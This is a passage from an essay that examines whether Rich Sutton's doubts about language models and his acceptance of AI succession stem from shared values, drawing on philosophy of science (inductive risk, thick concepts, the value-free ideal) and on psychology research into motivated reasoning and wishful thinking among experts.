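Both of Sutton's views may come from the goal-based definition of intelligence that he borrows from John McCarthy. Other researchers have defined intelligence similarly. According to *A Simple Definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy definitions of intelligence before defining it themselves as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

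This definition supports doubts about language models only when combined with the premise that they have no goals of their own. Accepting succession on the basis of the definition requires a different premise, that intelligence is what makes a mind worth having. A machine that pursues goals would then have what mattered most in people, and little would be lost in a future led by such machines. Someone who held the definition and both premises would reach both of Sutton's conclusions without wishful thinking.

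The premise about what makes a mind worth having is the value judgment that Hume's law requires. Sutton has come close to stating this premise. He told Patel that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence" and that a system without goals is "not anything special". Later in the interview he described intelligence as an "essential part of humanness".

Sutton's older essay, *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence* (2001), points the same way. In it he complained that the field had neglected its essential objective, which was to turn over responsibility for an AI system's decisions and organisation to the system itself. A program that works because its designers understood the problem does not meet that objective, however well it works. The same complaint applies to a language model, which owes much of its ability to human writing. Someone who wants AI systems to run themselves could plausibly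 come to accept them running other things too. But the essay was about who should organise an AI system, which is a much narrower question than who should organise the world.

Sutton wrote the essay in 2001, before anyone had built a large language model, so he did not adopt this standard in order to dismiss them. He may still have adopted it because he already liked the idea of self-governing machines.

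A shared definition could therefore explain why the two views go together, but it does not make either of them true, and it does not clearly exclude language models. McCarthy, in *Basic Questions*, adds that intelligence comes in varying kinds and degrees, and that some machines have it. Sutton's own account of goals used to be broad as well. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, summarises a 2016 essay in which Sutton asked whether a thermostat has a goal. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Sutton answered that a system has a goal when treating it as having one helps an observer understand its behaviour. A programming agent that rewrites its code until the tests pass has a goal by that standard, because the easiest way to predict what it will do next is to assume it is trying to pass the tests.

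Sutton was stricter when he spoke to Patel, and did not count next-token prediction as a goal because it leaves the world unchanged. McCarthy's full definition supports this objection because it includes the words "in the world" after "achieve goals", although Sutton left them out when he gave Patel the definition. Those words do not support the objection against an agent that edits files and runs programs, since those actions do change something. To exclude such an agent, Sutton would need to add and defend a new premise, for example that the goal must belong to the system itself and not to its users.

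If an expert's value claim and technical claim both came from one definition, an observer should not treat them as two separate judgments, because an error in the definition would weaken both.

### Words that describe and judge at once

Values can also enter through vocabulary. Words like "good" and "wrong" evaluate an action but barely describe it, while words like "cruel", "generous" and "selfish" do both. Philosophers call the second kind thick concepts, a term from Bernard Williams. He held that their use is "guided by the world", because the facts must fit, and also "action-guiding", because it often gives someone a reason to act.

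Hilary Putnam argued that nobody can split a word like "cruel" into a neutral description and an attitude. First Things' *Fact/Value Dichotomy* describes his reply to someone who proposes "causing deep suffering" as the descriptive part. Putnam points out that early doctors and dentists caused such suffering without being cruel, and that "deep" is itself partly an evaluation.

"Dead end" works in much the same way. The term is accurate only if the approach can't lead further. But calling language models a dead end also implies that students shouldn't study them and investors shouldn't fund them. And it assumes a particular goal. A company that wanted a programming assistant already has one, while a scientist who wanted to know how minds work might call language models a dead end even if they could do every job in the economy. The phrase in the 2025 interview is Patel's, from his title and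 introduction. Sutton said instead that language models start "in the wrong place", which also depends on the goal.

Sutton told Patel that language models are about "mimicking people", which is a fair description of how they first learn. People who speak of "mere mimicry" add the judgment that copying is an inferior way to learn, but one can accept the description without accepting that judgment.

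The philosopher Philippa Foot thought that some descriptions carry a judgment. In her example, anyone who grants that an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude, and calling it rude condemns it. A common reply is that the same argument fails for words whose values one rejects. Someone can grant that an act is an overt sexual display but refuse to condemn it as lewd. Likewise, someone can grant that a language model learned by copying people and think no worse of it. Patel takes this view because he believes that people learned to survive in the Arctic by copying their elders.

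The meaning of "intelligent" is less clear. Philosophers have noticed that a word like "artist" has two uses. A woman who makes sculptures for a living is an artist in one sense, but a critic may deny that she lives up to what an artist should be. People seem to use "intelligent" in both ways when they say that a model passes every exam but isn't really intelligent. They may mean that it lacks some ability, or they may be withholding praise, so people who agree about every test result can still disagree about whether the model is intelligent.

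One remedy is to replace the word "intelligence" with what it stands for. *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* proposes "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning how well an agent achieves its goals across many environments, divided by the resources it uses. Dividing by resources is necessary because a gift of ten billion dollars would help anyone achieve their goals without making them more intelligent. It would also make Sutton's complaint measurable. A model that needs the whole internet to learn a trade uses far more data than an apprentice who learns it in a year, even if the two end up equally skilled.

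Critics can also replace the other loaded phrases with predictions. A critic could replace "mere mimicry" with a prediction that a model's scores will fall by a stated amount on tasks unlike anything in its training text, and "dead end" with a forecast for a specific date, like the earlier one about learning an office job.

The philosopher John Dupré doubts that science can always use neutral vocabulary without losing something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, he thinks thick terms, which both describe and evaluate, are unavoidable wherever results bear on human interests. The charge of an electron matters to us only as knowledge, so describing it neutrally loses nothing. Whether machines can do people's work matters in many other ways, and a neutral test leaves out why people care. But caring about the answer need not affect what the answer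 is.

Lewens illustrates this with a case from the Covid-19 pandemic. Public Health England at first counted any death after a positive test as a Covid death, but later counted only deaths within 28 days of one. Officials had chosen the broad definition to avoid underestimating deaths, which was a value judgment about which error was worse. Once they had chosen it, the number of deaths that met it was a matter of fact.

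In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, Alexandrova calls a generalisation a "mixed claim" if defining its terms requires a normative standard. She wants scientists to keep such claims and develop rules for using them properly. "Language models will not reach general intelligence" is also a mixed claim, since somebody must decide which tasks count and how well a machine must do them. Sutton admires what a squirrel can learn about its surroundings, and the claim would be much easier to defend if the test measured that kind of learning than if it used examinations. Once the tasks and pass marks are public, anyone can check the result.

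### How sure is sure enough

Even if two researchers agree on a neutral test and on the probability that language models will fail it, their values can affect what they say in public. This is because of inductive risk, the philosophical term for the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim.

Rudner argued that this risk makes values an essential part of science. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists who accept or reject one have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wanted to know how much certainty the Manhattan Project's scientists had required that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

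Simple arithmetic shows how this applies to a statement about AI. Suppose a researcher believes with probability p that language models will not become AGI, and can either say so flatly or hold back. Let B be the gain from a flat statement that turns out to be right and L the loss from one that turns out to be wrong, and count holding back as zero.

| | Language models do not become AGI (probability p) | Language models become AGI (probability 1 − p) |
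|---|---|---|
| **State it flatly** | +B | −L |
| **Hold back** | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of the flat statement is pB − (1 − p)L. This is greater than zero when

p > L / (L + B)

A researcher might think that false reassurance would be disastrous because governments would stop preparing for AGI. She sets L at 99 and B at 1, so her threshold is 0.99. A colleague thinks that the loss and the gain are equal and sets both at 1, so his threshold is 0.5. Both have a credence of 0.9 that language models will not become AGI. Saying so flatly has an expected value of 0.9 − 9.9 = −9 for her, so she holds back. Its expected value for him is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so he says it. They disagree only about how bad it would be to be wrong, though an audience would think that they disagreed about the technology.

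Acceptance of succession could therefore change what a person says without changing what they believe. Someone who sees nothing terrible in machines taking over has less to fear from a premature "no" than someone who dreads that outcome, so they may speak more bluntly even with the same credence. This could be true of Sutton, but his blunt remarks don't establish it. He has another reason to put L low, because he tells audiences to expect general intelligence by a different route, and listeners who believed him would keep preparing for it. He may also put B high, if he thinks that speaking bluntly would move talent and money to better research.

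The formula also has the odd consequence that a researcher should sometimes flatly assert something he thinks is probably false. If B is four times L, for example, the threshold drops to 0.2. A threshold that low can be sensible for an action. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, points out that emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. But treating a patient for a possible heart attack is different from telling him he is having one. Assertion requires some minimum of belief, which the formula leaves out.

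### Jeffrey's reply and Douglas's answer

Richard Jeffrey relied on that difference in his reply to Rudner, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do.

Jeffrey's main example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to know whether to inject a child with it, and a vet whether to inject a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey and not for the child. A scientist who declares the vaccine safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly. Applying the strictest user's standard doesn't help, because that standard would be wrong for everyone else. If the scientist reports a probability, the doctor and the vet can each combine it with their own stakes.

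Claims about language models have an even wider range of users. If a researcher reports a credence of 0.9 that language models will fail, it might be reasonable for a student choosing a research topic to bet against them and for a ministry that plans for emergencies to keep preparing for them to succeed. Neither needs to know what the researcher thinks about succession.

Jeffrey admitted that his view had difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports a hypothesis, and it doesn't resemble ordinary science, where electrodynamics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without probabilities. Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply, and said that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so must have judged the evidence for it to be strong enough. Douglas agrees, and adds that moving the value judgment back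 a level makes it harder to see and discuss.

Jeffrey answered that it is no more a scientist's job to accept hypotheses about probabilities than to accept any others. That answer works only if reporting a credence differs from asserting a theory about it. The two do differ, because a person can report being 90% confident without first proving anything about their own confidence.

But a credence is worth reporting only if it rests on a fair reading of the evidence, and Douglas's stronger argument is that values influence that reading too.

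Her example is a study, completed in 1978, in which researchers examined liver slides for tumours in rats exposed to dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and arrived at different cancer rates. A pathologist judging a doubtful slide risks either causing needless regulation by calling it cancerous or leaving people exposed by calling it healthy. Someone has to classify the slides before anyone can calculate a probability.

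AI researchers similarly have to choose how to classify results. Patel offered success on Olympiad problems as evidence that language models generalise. Sutton replied that if a problem has only one right answer and a system finds it, "that's not called generalization". Someone who classifies the results as Sutton does will report a lower probability of AGI from language models than someone who classifies them as Patel does, even if both reason perfectly from there.

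The dispute is still open. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, and Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, defends Jeffrey's reply. For forecasts about AI, Jeffrey's advice works well at the last step, when a researcher decides what to announce, but it helps less with the earlier choices about what counts as evidence.

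### Direct and indirect roles for values

Rudner and Jeffrey were arguing over what philosophers now call the value-free ideal. It holds that scientists should keep moral, political and personal values out of gathering evidence and assessing theories as far as they can, though such values may guide their choice of topic. Douglas rejects the ideal, but in *Values in Science* she distinguishes two roles for values. A value has a direct role when it is a reason for a choice, as when a scientist studies a subject because she finds it interesting. It has an indirect role when it helps to decide whether the evidence is sufficient, given the consequences of a mistake. Douglas allows only the indirect role when scientists assess evidence, because otherwise wanting a result would count as a reason to believe it.

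Sutton can reasonably devote his career to machines that learn for themselves because he would be proud to see them succeed. He can also reasonably state a view without hedging when he is 90% confident in it, because he thinks an error would do little harm. But he would be wrong to conclude that language models will fail just because a future led by imitators would disappoint him.

People often can't see which role a value plays, even in their own reasoning. Douglas suggests watching how a scientist responds to new evidence. If the scientist's claims never change, either the scientist cares overwhelmingly about avoiding one kind of error or a value has taken the place of evidence. Sutton partly passes this test, since by June 2026 he had acknowledged that some systems built on language models make real discoveries. The test doesn't account for people who hold that language models are unintelligent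 by definition. They won't change their minds either, but the cause may be the definition rather than a value.

Elliott (2013), in *Douglas on Values*, finds the distinction ambiguous, and some cases are hard to classify. Suppose a researcher fears false reassurance about AI and so picks a test that language models are likely to pass. That choice could be reasonable caution or a way to reach a conclusion chosen in advance.

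Lewens argues that values sometimes deserve a direct role even in science. In 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature began to treat African elephants as two species, so one "vulnerable" species became one "endangered" and one "critically endangered" species. Lewens does not say that the union split the species to raise their threat status, but he cites biologists who openly recommended whichever definition of a species would do most for conservation. Their values directly and properly supported their conclusion because the question was which definition to use.

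AI research is in a similar position. McCarthy thought there was not yet a solid definition of intelligence that didn't refer to human intelligence. Sutton can fairly argue for a definition based on goals on the grounds that it picks out the machines he thinks most worth building. But if he does, he can't present "language models are not intelligent" as a discovery about them.

The value-free ideal permits cognitive values, such as accuracy and simplicity. Douglas thinks this is too lenient, since a simple theory is more likely to be true only if the world is simple. Sutton told Patel that he was "always hoping or rooting for the simple basic principles", and that it was gratifying to see them win. This preference is unrelated to his views on succession and bears much more closely on his technical judgment than they do.

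### Which parts can be freed of values

Of the claims people make with the phrase "dead end", forecasts are the easiest to separate from values. Once a forecast has a stated test and date, values can't affect whether a system passes, though they will have guided the choice of test. To limit how much values affect the interpretation of evidence, forecasters can say in advance which results would raise or lower their probability, and report how that probability changes if doubtful results are classified the other way.

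Nobody can test the claim that language models are not intelligent without first breaking it into parts. Some parts are claims about particular abilities, such as learning a new job without forgetting an old one. The rest is a choice of definition, which people can defend as useful but not as true.

The claim that "language models are a poor starting point" cannot be entirely free of values, because it is advice. It combines a forecast about what different lines of research will yield with a view about what the research is for. A person who wants to understand minds and a person who wants to cure diseases could agree on the whole forecast and still give opposite advice. But they can at least state the forecast and the aim separately.

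Values also affect how sure a speaker must be before saying flatly that language models will not become AGI. The speaker can give a probability instead, or say how bad an error would be.

None of these corrections affects how a person arrived at the probability. If wanting an outcome has raised someone's credence in it from 0.7 to 0.9, their forecast will still be 0.9 even if they word it neutrally and date it carefully.

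## What motivated reasoning is and how far it sways experts

According to *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review that became the standard account of the subject in psychology, wanting something to be true affects which memories, rules and standards a person uses to judge it. The desire alone is rarely enough to make them believe it. Kunda distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer.

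Accuracy goals mostly improve reasoning. Psychologists have created them by making mistakes matter more, for example by telling people they will have to justify their judgments to others. People in these experiments thought harder and relied less on ethnic stereotypes when they graded essays. The warning helped only if it came before they saw the evidence. It can't help people who know no better method, and it can make judgments worse. In one experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details.

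Kunda argues that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They accept the conclusion only if they can make a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. A student who hopes to do well at university may recall past successes more readily than failures, then work out why someone with their personality would succeed. The student doesn't notice that other memories would have supported the opposite conclusion. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she takes from earlier psychologists.

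A person can therefore be sincere and still have reasoned from a motive. But strong evidence forces people to accept conclusions they dislike, so motives can influence reasoning most when the evidence can reasonably be interpreted in several ways.

### How a wish shapes a conclusion

People's hopes can affect which evidence they find. A researcher who hopes that a method will fail may remember its failures, talk to colleagues who collect them, and read fewer reports of its successes. The researcher then has a lopsided sample of the evidence, even if all of it is accurate.

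People also set stricter tests for evidence they don't like. In a 1987 experiment, Kunda gave students an article that linked caffeine to a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little, but coffee drinking made no such difference among men. If heavy coffee drinkers doubted the article only because they knew more about coffee, the men among them should have doubted it too.

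Forecasters have to choose a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as similar. To estimate whether a new drug will pass its trials, a forecaster could look at the record of all new drugs, drugs from the same company, or drugs that work in the same way. These records give different odds, and a forecaster can defend any of them. AI forecasters have the same freedom, since they can compare language models with earlier methods that stalled or with ones that kept improving.

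People can also stop looking once they find an answer they like. Suppose a researcher could analyse some data in five reasonable ways, each with a 20% chance of supporting her view by luck. If she tries them in turn and stops at the first result she likes, her chance of finding one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, even if she does nothing improper at any step. This assumes the analyses are independent. Real analyses of the same data overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 20%.

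### Similar effects with other causes

Desirability bias, or wishful thinking, is a kind of motivated reasoning in which people judge a future outcome more likely because they want it. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, explain why it might be weaker than other kinds. People who make a prediction often know that events will prove them right or wrong, and they don't want to look foolish or be disappointed. People's opinions of their own personality are never checked this way, and a forecast with no date has little of this protection against bias.

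The affect heuristic is a shortcut in which people judge a technology's risks and benefits by how much they like it. In experiments from 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues told people that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits. People then tended to rate its risks as lower, although they had learned nothing about them. They may have relied on their liking for the technology without necessarily wanting it to be safe.

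The legal scholar Dan Kahan uses the term "identity-protective reasoning" for reaching whatever conclusion keeps a person in good standing with a group. The person wants to belong and may have no preference about the outcome itself. For example, a researcher whose colleagues all expect AI to take over might come to expect it too, even while dreading it.

Researcher allegiance is a prior commitment to a method. Committed researchers can want the method to succeed, like it and have colleagues who share their commitment, so allegiance may work through any of the processes above. It also brings expertise, and someone who has spent thirty years on a method may judge it favourably because of what they have learned in that time.

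People also make mistakes without any motive. Krizan and Windschitl give the example of people who underestimate their risk of a disease because nobody has told them what makes a person vulnerable to it. Better information would correct this error, but reversing their wishes would not. If a wish had caused the error, reversing the wish should reverse the error too. To detect wishful thinking, researchers therefore need to change what people want and see whether their expectations follow.

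### Wishful thinking in the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, people's hopes and expectations are closely correlated. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Krizan and Windschitl list similar results for sports fans and even professional investment managers. But these correlations don't show that hopes cause expectations. What voters know about a candidate may make them both like the candidate and expect a victory, and some voters start to support a candidate because they expect him to win.

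Krizan and Windschitl therefore reviewed only experiments in which researchers varied how much people wanted an outcome they could not control. Most followed a design that the psychologist Rose Marks used with children in 1951. She showed each child packs of cards, said how many of the cards were pictures, and asked whether the child expected to draw one. Drawing a picture won a point with some packs and lost a point with others. When a tenth of the cards were pictures, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose one. The effect was much smaller in adults. When Francis Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates in 1953, they expected a winning card 61% of the time and a losing card 48% of the time.

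The review combined the experiments by type:

| What people judged | What they reported | Sample | Average effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | A yes-or-no prediction | 841 people, 12 samples | Odds ratio 2.26 (1.89 to 2.71) |
| Games of chance | A probability or level of confidence | 286 people, 9 samples | 0.01 standard deviations (−0.10 to 0.12) |
| Contests and other realistic events | A probability | 409 people, 5 samples | 0.20 standard deviations (0.08 to 0.31) |

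An odds ratio of 2.26 means that if 40% of people predict a particular card when they don't want it, about 60% predict it when they do. This is a moderate effect by the usual conventions. But when people gave a probability for the same kind of event, their wishes had practically no effect.

Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people who know half the cards are marked report 50% when asked for a probability. But knowing this doesn't tell them which card to predict, so they may as well name the one they want. If this is right, some of the apparent wishful thinking in yes-or-no predictions is only tie-breaking. It also gives a reason, besides Jeffrey's philosophical ones, to ask experts for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, which leave more room for wishes to influence them.

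The average effect for realistic events is small, and it is probably an overestimate because it leaves out two experiments that found no significant effect but did not report enough detail to include. Individual results also vary widely. In one experiment on a darts match between two arbitrary teams, people strongly favoured their own side. In a trivia contest that Krizan and Windschitl ran themselves, people were too optimistic about their teammate on easy subjects and too pessimistic on hard ones, so wanting a win didn't make them more optimistic overall.

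Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, tested for the bias in seven experiments and found almost no sign of it. In four of them, people looked at a coloured grid or a jar of beads and estimated the chance of drawing a given colour. Their estimates were no higher when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. In two more, people read stories about rivals, such as parents fighting for custody. Making one rival more appealing did not make readers think that rival would win, though the promise of a prize had a slight effect. In the last experiment, people estimated the chance of a large weekly change in the Dow Jones share index, and those who would win a prize if it happened thought it no more likely than the others did. The participants could also earn money for accuracy, which may have suppressed the bias.

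From these results, Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that desire, if it has any effect, changes which evidence comes to mind, and that wishes don't affect the probability people assign once the evidence is fixed. An experiment by William Klein, included in Krizan and Windschitl's review, fits this idea. People predicted who would win a contest to estimate the number of dots in a display, and stood to gain $15 if a particular contestant won. Their hopes affected their predictions only after they had seen the result of the first of ten rounds, so they seem to have needed some evidence first.

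More recent experiments have found a stronger effect when people are afraid. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,714 people had to recognise patterns on a screen. Some patterns could bring an electric shock or a loss of money, and people were worse at identifying those. The effect was stronger when the patterns were ambiguous. Paying people for accuracy reduced it only when effort could make the pattern clearer. The effect disappeared when the experiments offered gains instead of losses, which suggests that dread leads people to deceive themselves more than hope does. If that also holds for opinions about AI, people who fear succession have a stronger motive to doubt language models than people who welcome it.

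Psychologists haven't settled how wishful thinking works. Vosgerau (2010) proposed in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?* that high stakes excite people, who then mistake their excitement for a sign that the event is likely. In 2016, two other psychologists repeated the work and found evidence that there was no effect.

### Football fans who did not learn

A small prize may be too weak to produce the kind of wish people have about their health or their life's work. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, therefore studied American football fans, who care a great deal and get a clear result every week. They invited 902 fans to predict the winner and score margin of each game in the 2008 season, paid for accuracy, and analysed the 386 fans who answered in at least 14 of the 17 weeks.

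The fans picked their favourite team to win 69% of the time, though these teams won half their games on average. Fans were 19 percentage points more likely to predict a win for a team if it was their favourite. After the researchers adjusted for the bookmakers' forecast, the team's record and how well the fan knew the team, the gap was still 16 points. The bias was as strong after four months as after four weeks.

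Over the season, the fans got better at telling which games their team would win, but they remained too hopeful about all of them. People can therefore become more knowledgeable and stay biased, and an expert who is good at telling strong cases from weak ones may still be consistently biased in one direction.

The bias was largest for close games. When the bookmakers gave a team an even chance, about 70% of its fans predicted a win. That figure is the share of fans who picked their team, and every one of them might have thought the odds were 51 to 49. It therefore doesn't show, as Massey and colleagues say, that an even chance looks like a 70% chance to such fans. The predicted score margins are better evidence, because fans expected their team to do better on those too.

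Some fans may have picked their team out of loyalty rather than belief, since the rewards for accuracy were small (up to $3.50 a week for each fan, and a $50 gift card for the week's best forecaster). Massey and colleagues reply that loyalty would not easily explain why fans also favoured other teams they liked, or why they were more optimistic in weeks when they wanted a win more. The weekly comparison is limited, though, because fans made their predictions before rating how much they wanted a win, and predicting a win may have made them want it more.

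### Toxicologists and psychotherapy researchers

Experts may be harder to sway than football fans because they have training, methods and colleagues to correct them. Toxicology is a useful test because toxicologists usually have to infer the danger to people from experiments on animals. Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic surveyed members of the American Society of Toxicology for *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992). The members disagreed sharply about whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effects on human health. Those in industry tended to see chemicals as less dangerous than those in universities or government did. In a later survey of British toxicologists, Slovic and colleagues found that judgments also varied with worldview, meaning their general attitudes to matters such as authority and technology.

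Employers may sway the toxicologists who work for them. But toxicologists who already think chemicals are fairly safe may be more willing to work for a chemical company, and company toxicologists may see safety data that outsiders don't. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

Psychotherapy trials often compare two treatments, and reviewers can judge which one the investigators favoured, for example because they had invented it. In 1999, Lester Luborsky and colleagues examined 29 such comparisons and found a correlation of 0.85 between the researchers' allegiance and the outcome. That is much higher than the average of about 0.26 that Thomas Munder and colleagues found when they combined 30 meta-analyses in 2013. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in results that allegiance accounts for statistically, which is 72% in Luborsky's sample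 and 7% in Munder's.

Even the smaller correlation may not reflect bias. Yan Leykin and Robert DeRubeis pointed out in 2009 that researchers may favour a treatment because it has worked well, in which case it should continue to do well in their trials. To test this, Munder and colleagues looked at treatments for post-traumatic stress that seemed about equally effective overall, and the investigators' favourites still tended to do better. That is evidence of some bias, but not necessarily in anyone's reasoning. Investigators may have better-trained therapists deliver their own treatment, and may test it against a weak version of the rival. Someone who reasoned impartially about the results would then still reach a biased conclusion, because the data were biased.

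### Seventy-one teams and one set of data

To see whether values affect the analysis itself, researchers need to give different people the same data. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues, 2022) had 161 researchers in 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams reached widely different answers, and the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs barely predicted which answer a team reached. Even after the organisers coded every decision they could identify, more than 95% of the variation in the results remained unexplained.

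Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed these data and reported that researchers' values had affected their results after all. They used 1,253 statistical models from 158 researchers in 71 teams. Before the analysis began, the organisers had asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau classed 31 teams as pro-immigration and 9 as anti-immigration. On average, the pro-immigration teams found that immigration slightly raised support for social programmes (0.014 on the paper's scale), while the anti-immigration teams found that it slightly lowered support (−0.019).

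That gap of 0.033 is small, but it grew to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031, when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, skills, experience and size. The larger gap would move a team from the 16th percentile of all the estimates to the 63rd. Five design choices together accounted for about two-thirds of this larger gap. One was whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by the number of people arriving. Both measures are reasonable, as we would expect from Kunda's account. Other participants reviewed the designs without knowing whose they were, and on average gave lower marks to both kinds of partisan team than to moderate teams.

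Borjas and Breznau offer the innocent explanation that analysis takes time, and researchers may stop when they find a result that makes an appealing story. The data can't confirm this because nobody recorded the analyses that teams tried and abandoned. They also call their study exploratory, because the experiment's organisers had designed it for another purpose, and acknowledge that nine anti-immigration teams is a very small number.

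Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but found that the result depended on a few decisions. The most important was how to adjust for discipline. Four teams were each the only one in their category, so the adjustment effectively excluded them from the estimate of ideology's effect. Their 80 results went against the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories to include these teams, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They also tried 84 versions of the analysis. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a commentary that quotes their paper, only three versions gave a significant positive result, the one Borjas and Breznau preferred and two close variants.

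Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that they made no coding error and that nothing in the criticism requires a correction. They had originally reported that ideology had a significant effect, at a lenient threshold, in 88% of 883 versions of the analysis. Each side's conclusion is supported by the set of analyses it considers reasonable.

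A finding that depends on how one classifies four teams is weak evidence that ideology biased the results. There is better support for the original finding that competent researchers can reach opposite answers to the same question using the same data. Their values could have affected their answers, but most of the variation has some other source that nobody has identified.

### Different values or different starting beliefs

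Borjas and Breznau also describe experiments on peer review. In one, psychologists judged a manuscript about student activists who had occupied a campus building. The researchers randomly gave each reviewer a version in which the activists had either better or worse well-being than other students. Left-leaning reviewers thought more highly of the version favorable to the activists, although only the results differed. A study of Norwegian researchers found a similar preference for conclusions that suited the left.

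In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand explain why this apparent case of bias may not be one. People with different politics usually hold different beliefs about the facts, because they have read different things and trust different sources. A reviewer who already has reason to think that activists are well adjusted also has reason to suspect a mistake in a study that finds the opposite, and may mark it down even without caring how activists are doing. Economists and statisticians call this an identification problem, because political motivation and prior beliefs would produce the same data.

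The arithmetic is simple. Suppose an optimist and a sceptic read a study which reports that a treatment works. Both think there is a 50% chance that the study is sound. They agree that a sound study always gets the right answer and that an unsound one is no better than a coin toss. If p is the probability that a reader gave the treatment of working beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives

P(study is sound | it reports success) = p / (p + 0.5)

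The optimist, who started out 80% confident in the treatment, now thinks the study is 62% likely to be sound. The sceptic, who started at 20%, puts it at 29%. Both have learned from the study, and the optimist's confidence in the treatment has risen to 92% and the sceptic's to 43%. Neither has any wish about the treatment, but to an observer they would seem to be applying different standards to the same study, each in favour of their own opinion.

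The same reasoning applies to an experiment from 1979. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed 48 students two studies of the death penalty, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it, and each group thought the study that supported its view was better. Psychologists have often cited this as motivated reasoning, but the students' earlier beliefs about deterrence could explain it. This objection is older than Tappin and colleagues' paper. Kunda wrote that critics in the 1970s had reinterpreted every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning this way, which was why she wanted psychologists to study the mechanisms.

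Even if the objection is right, people may still be biased. The sceptic's 20% may itself be the product of years of motivated reading, and reasoning fairly from it would preserve the bias. Tappin and colleagues argue only that an observer can't detect this bias by comparing how people with different values judge the same evidence.

To separate a wish from a prior belief, a study would need:

- random assignment of the wish, so that people who want different outcomes start with the same beliefs on average;
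- the same information for everyone, presented so that it draws no more attention to one outcome than to the other;
- a record of what people believed before they saw the evidence;
- some reward for accuracy, so that people say what they think and not merely what they would like.

Laboratory experiments with prizes come close to this, and they are the ones that find little wishful thinking in probabilities. Any change in belief is also hard to interpret. In five experiments published in 2024, David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger studied people who felt better or worse than they had expected to. They argue that people can treat this surprise as information, so moving towards a desired belief may be consistent with Bayesian reasoning. In *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, Borghi and Shankar (2025) found the first three experiments robust, but could not fully reproduce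 the other two because some data and code were missing.

Researchers can randomly assign which side an expert works for, though not the expert's moral convictions. In 2013, Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files. They led some, chosen at random, to believe they were working for the prosecution and the others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations, which is a large effect. The gap was wider on the scale that required more judgment.

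Because the experts were randomly assigned to clients, differences in their prior beliefs can't explain this result. It is the best evidence here that a motive can change an expert's professional judgment. But it concerns loyalty to a paying client whose preferred answer the expert knows. Someone's opinion about the distant future of humanity may influence their technical work much less, or hardly at all.

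To study convictions of that kind, researchers would have to follow the same experts over time. They could record each expert's probabilities, ask in advance which results would change them, and later check whether they changed as the expert had said they would. They could also compare experts who started with the same probability but wanted different outcomes. If those who hoped a method would fail gave up their doubts more slowly, prior beliefs would be a less likely explanation, though the experts might still differ in other ways.

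### How much bias to expect from an expert

We can reasonably expect values to have some influence on expert judgment, and more where the evidence is ambiguous, the experts have many choices to make and nobody will check the answer soon. Claims about whether language models can lead to general intelligence often meet all three conditions. We should still expect the influence to be modest, because most studies of experts are correlational and the most direct study of ideology in data analysis is disputed. Single studies in this field also deserve caution. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a large project that found similar success rates across economics, sociology, political science and other fields.

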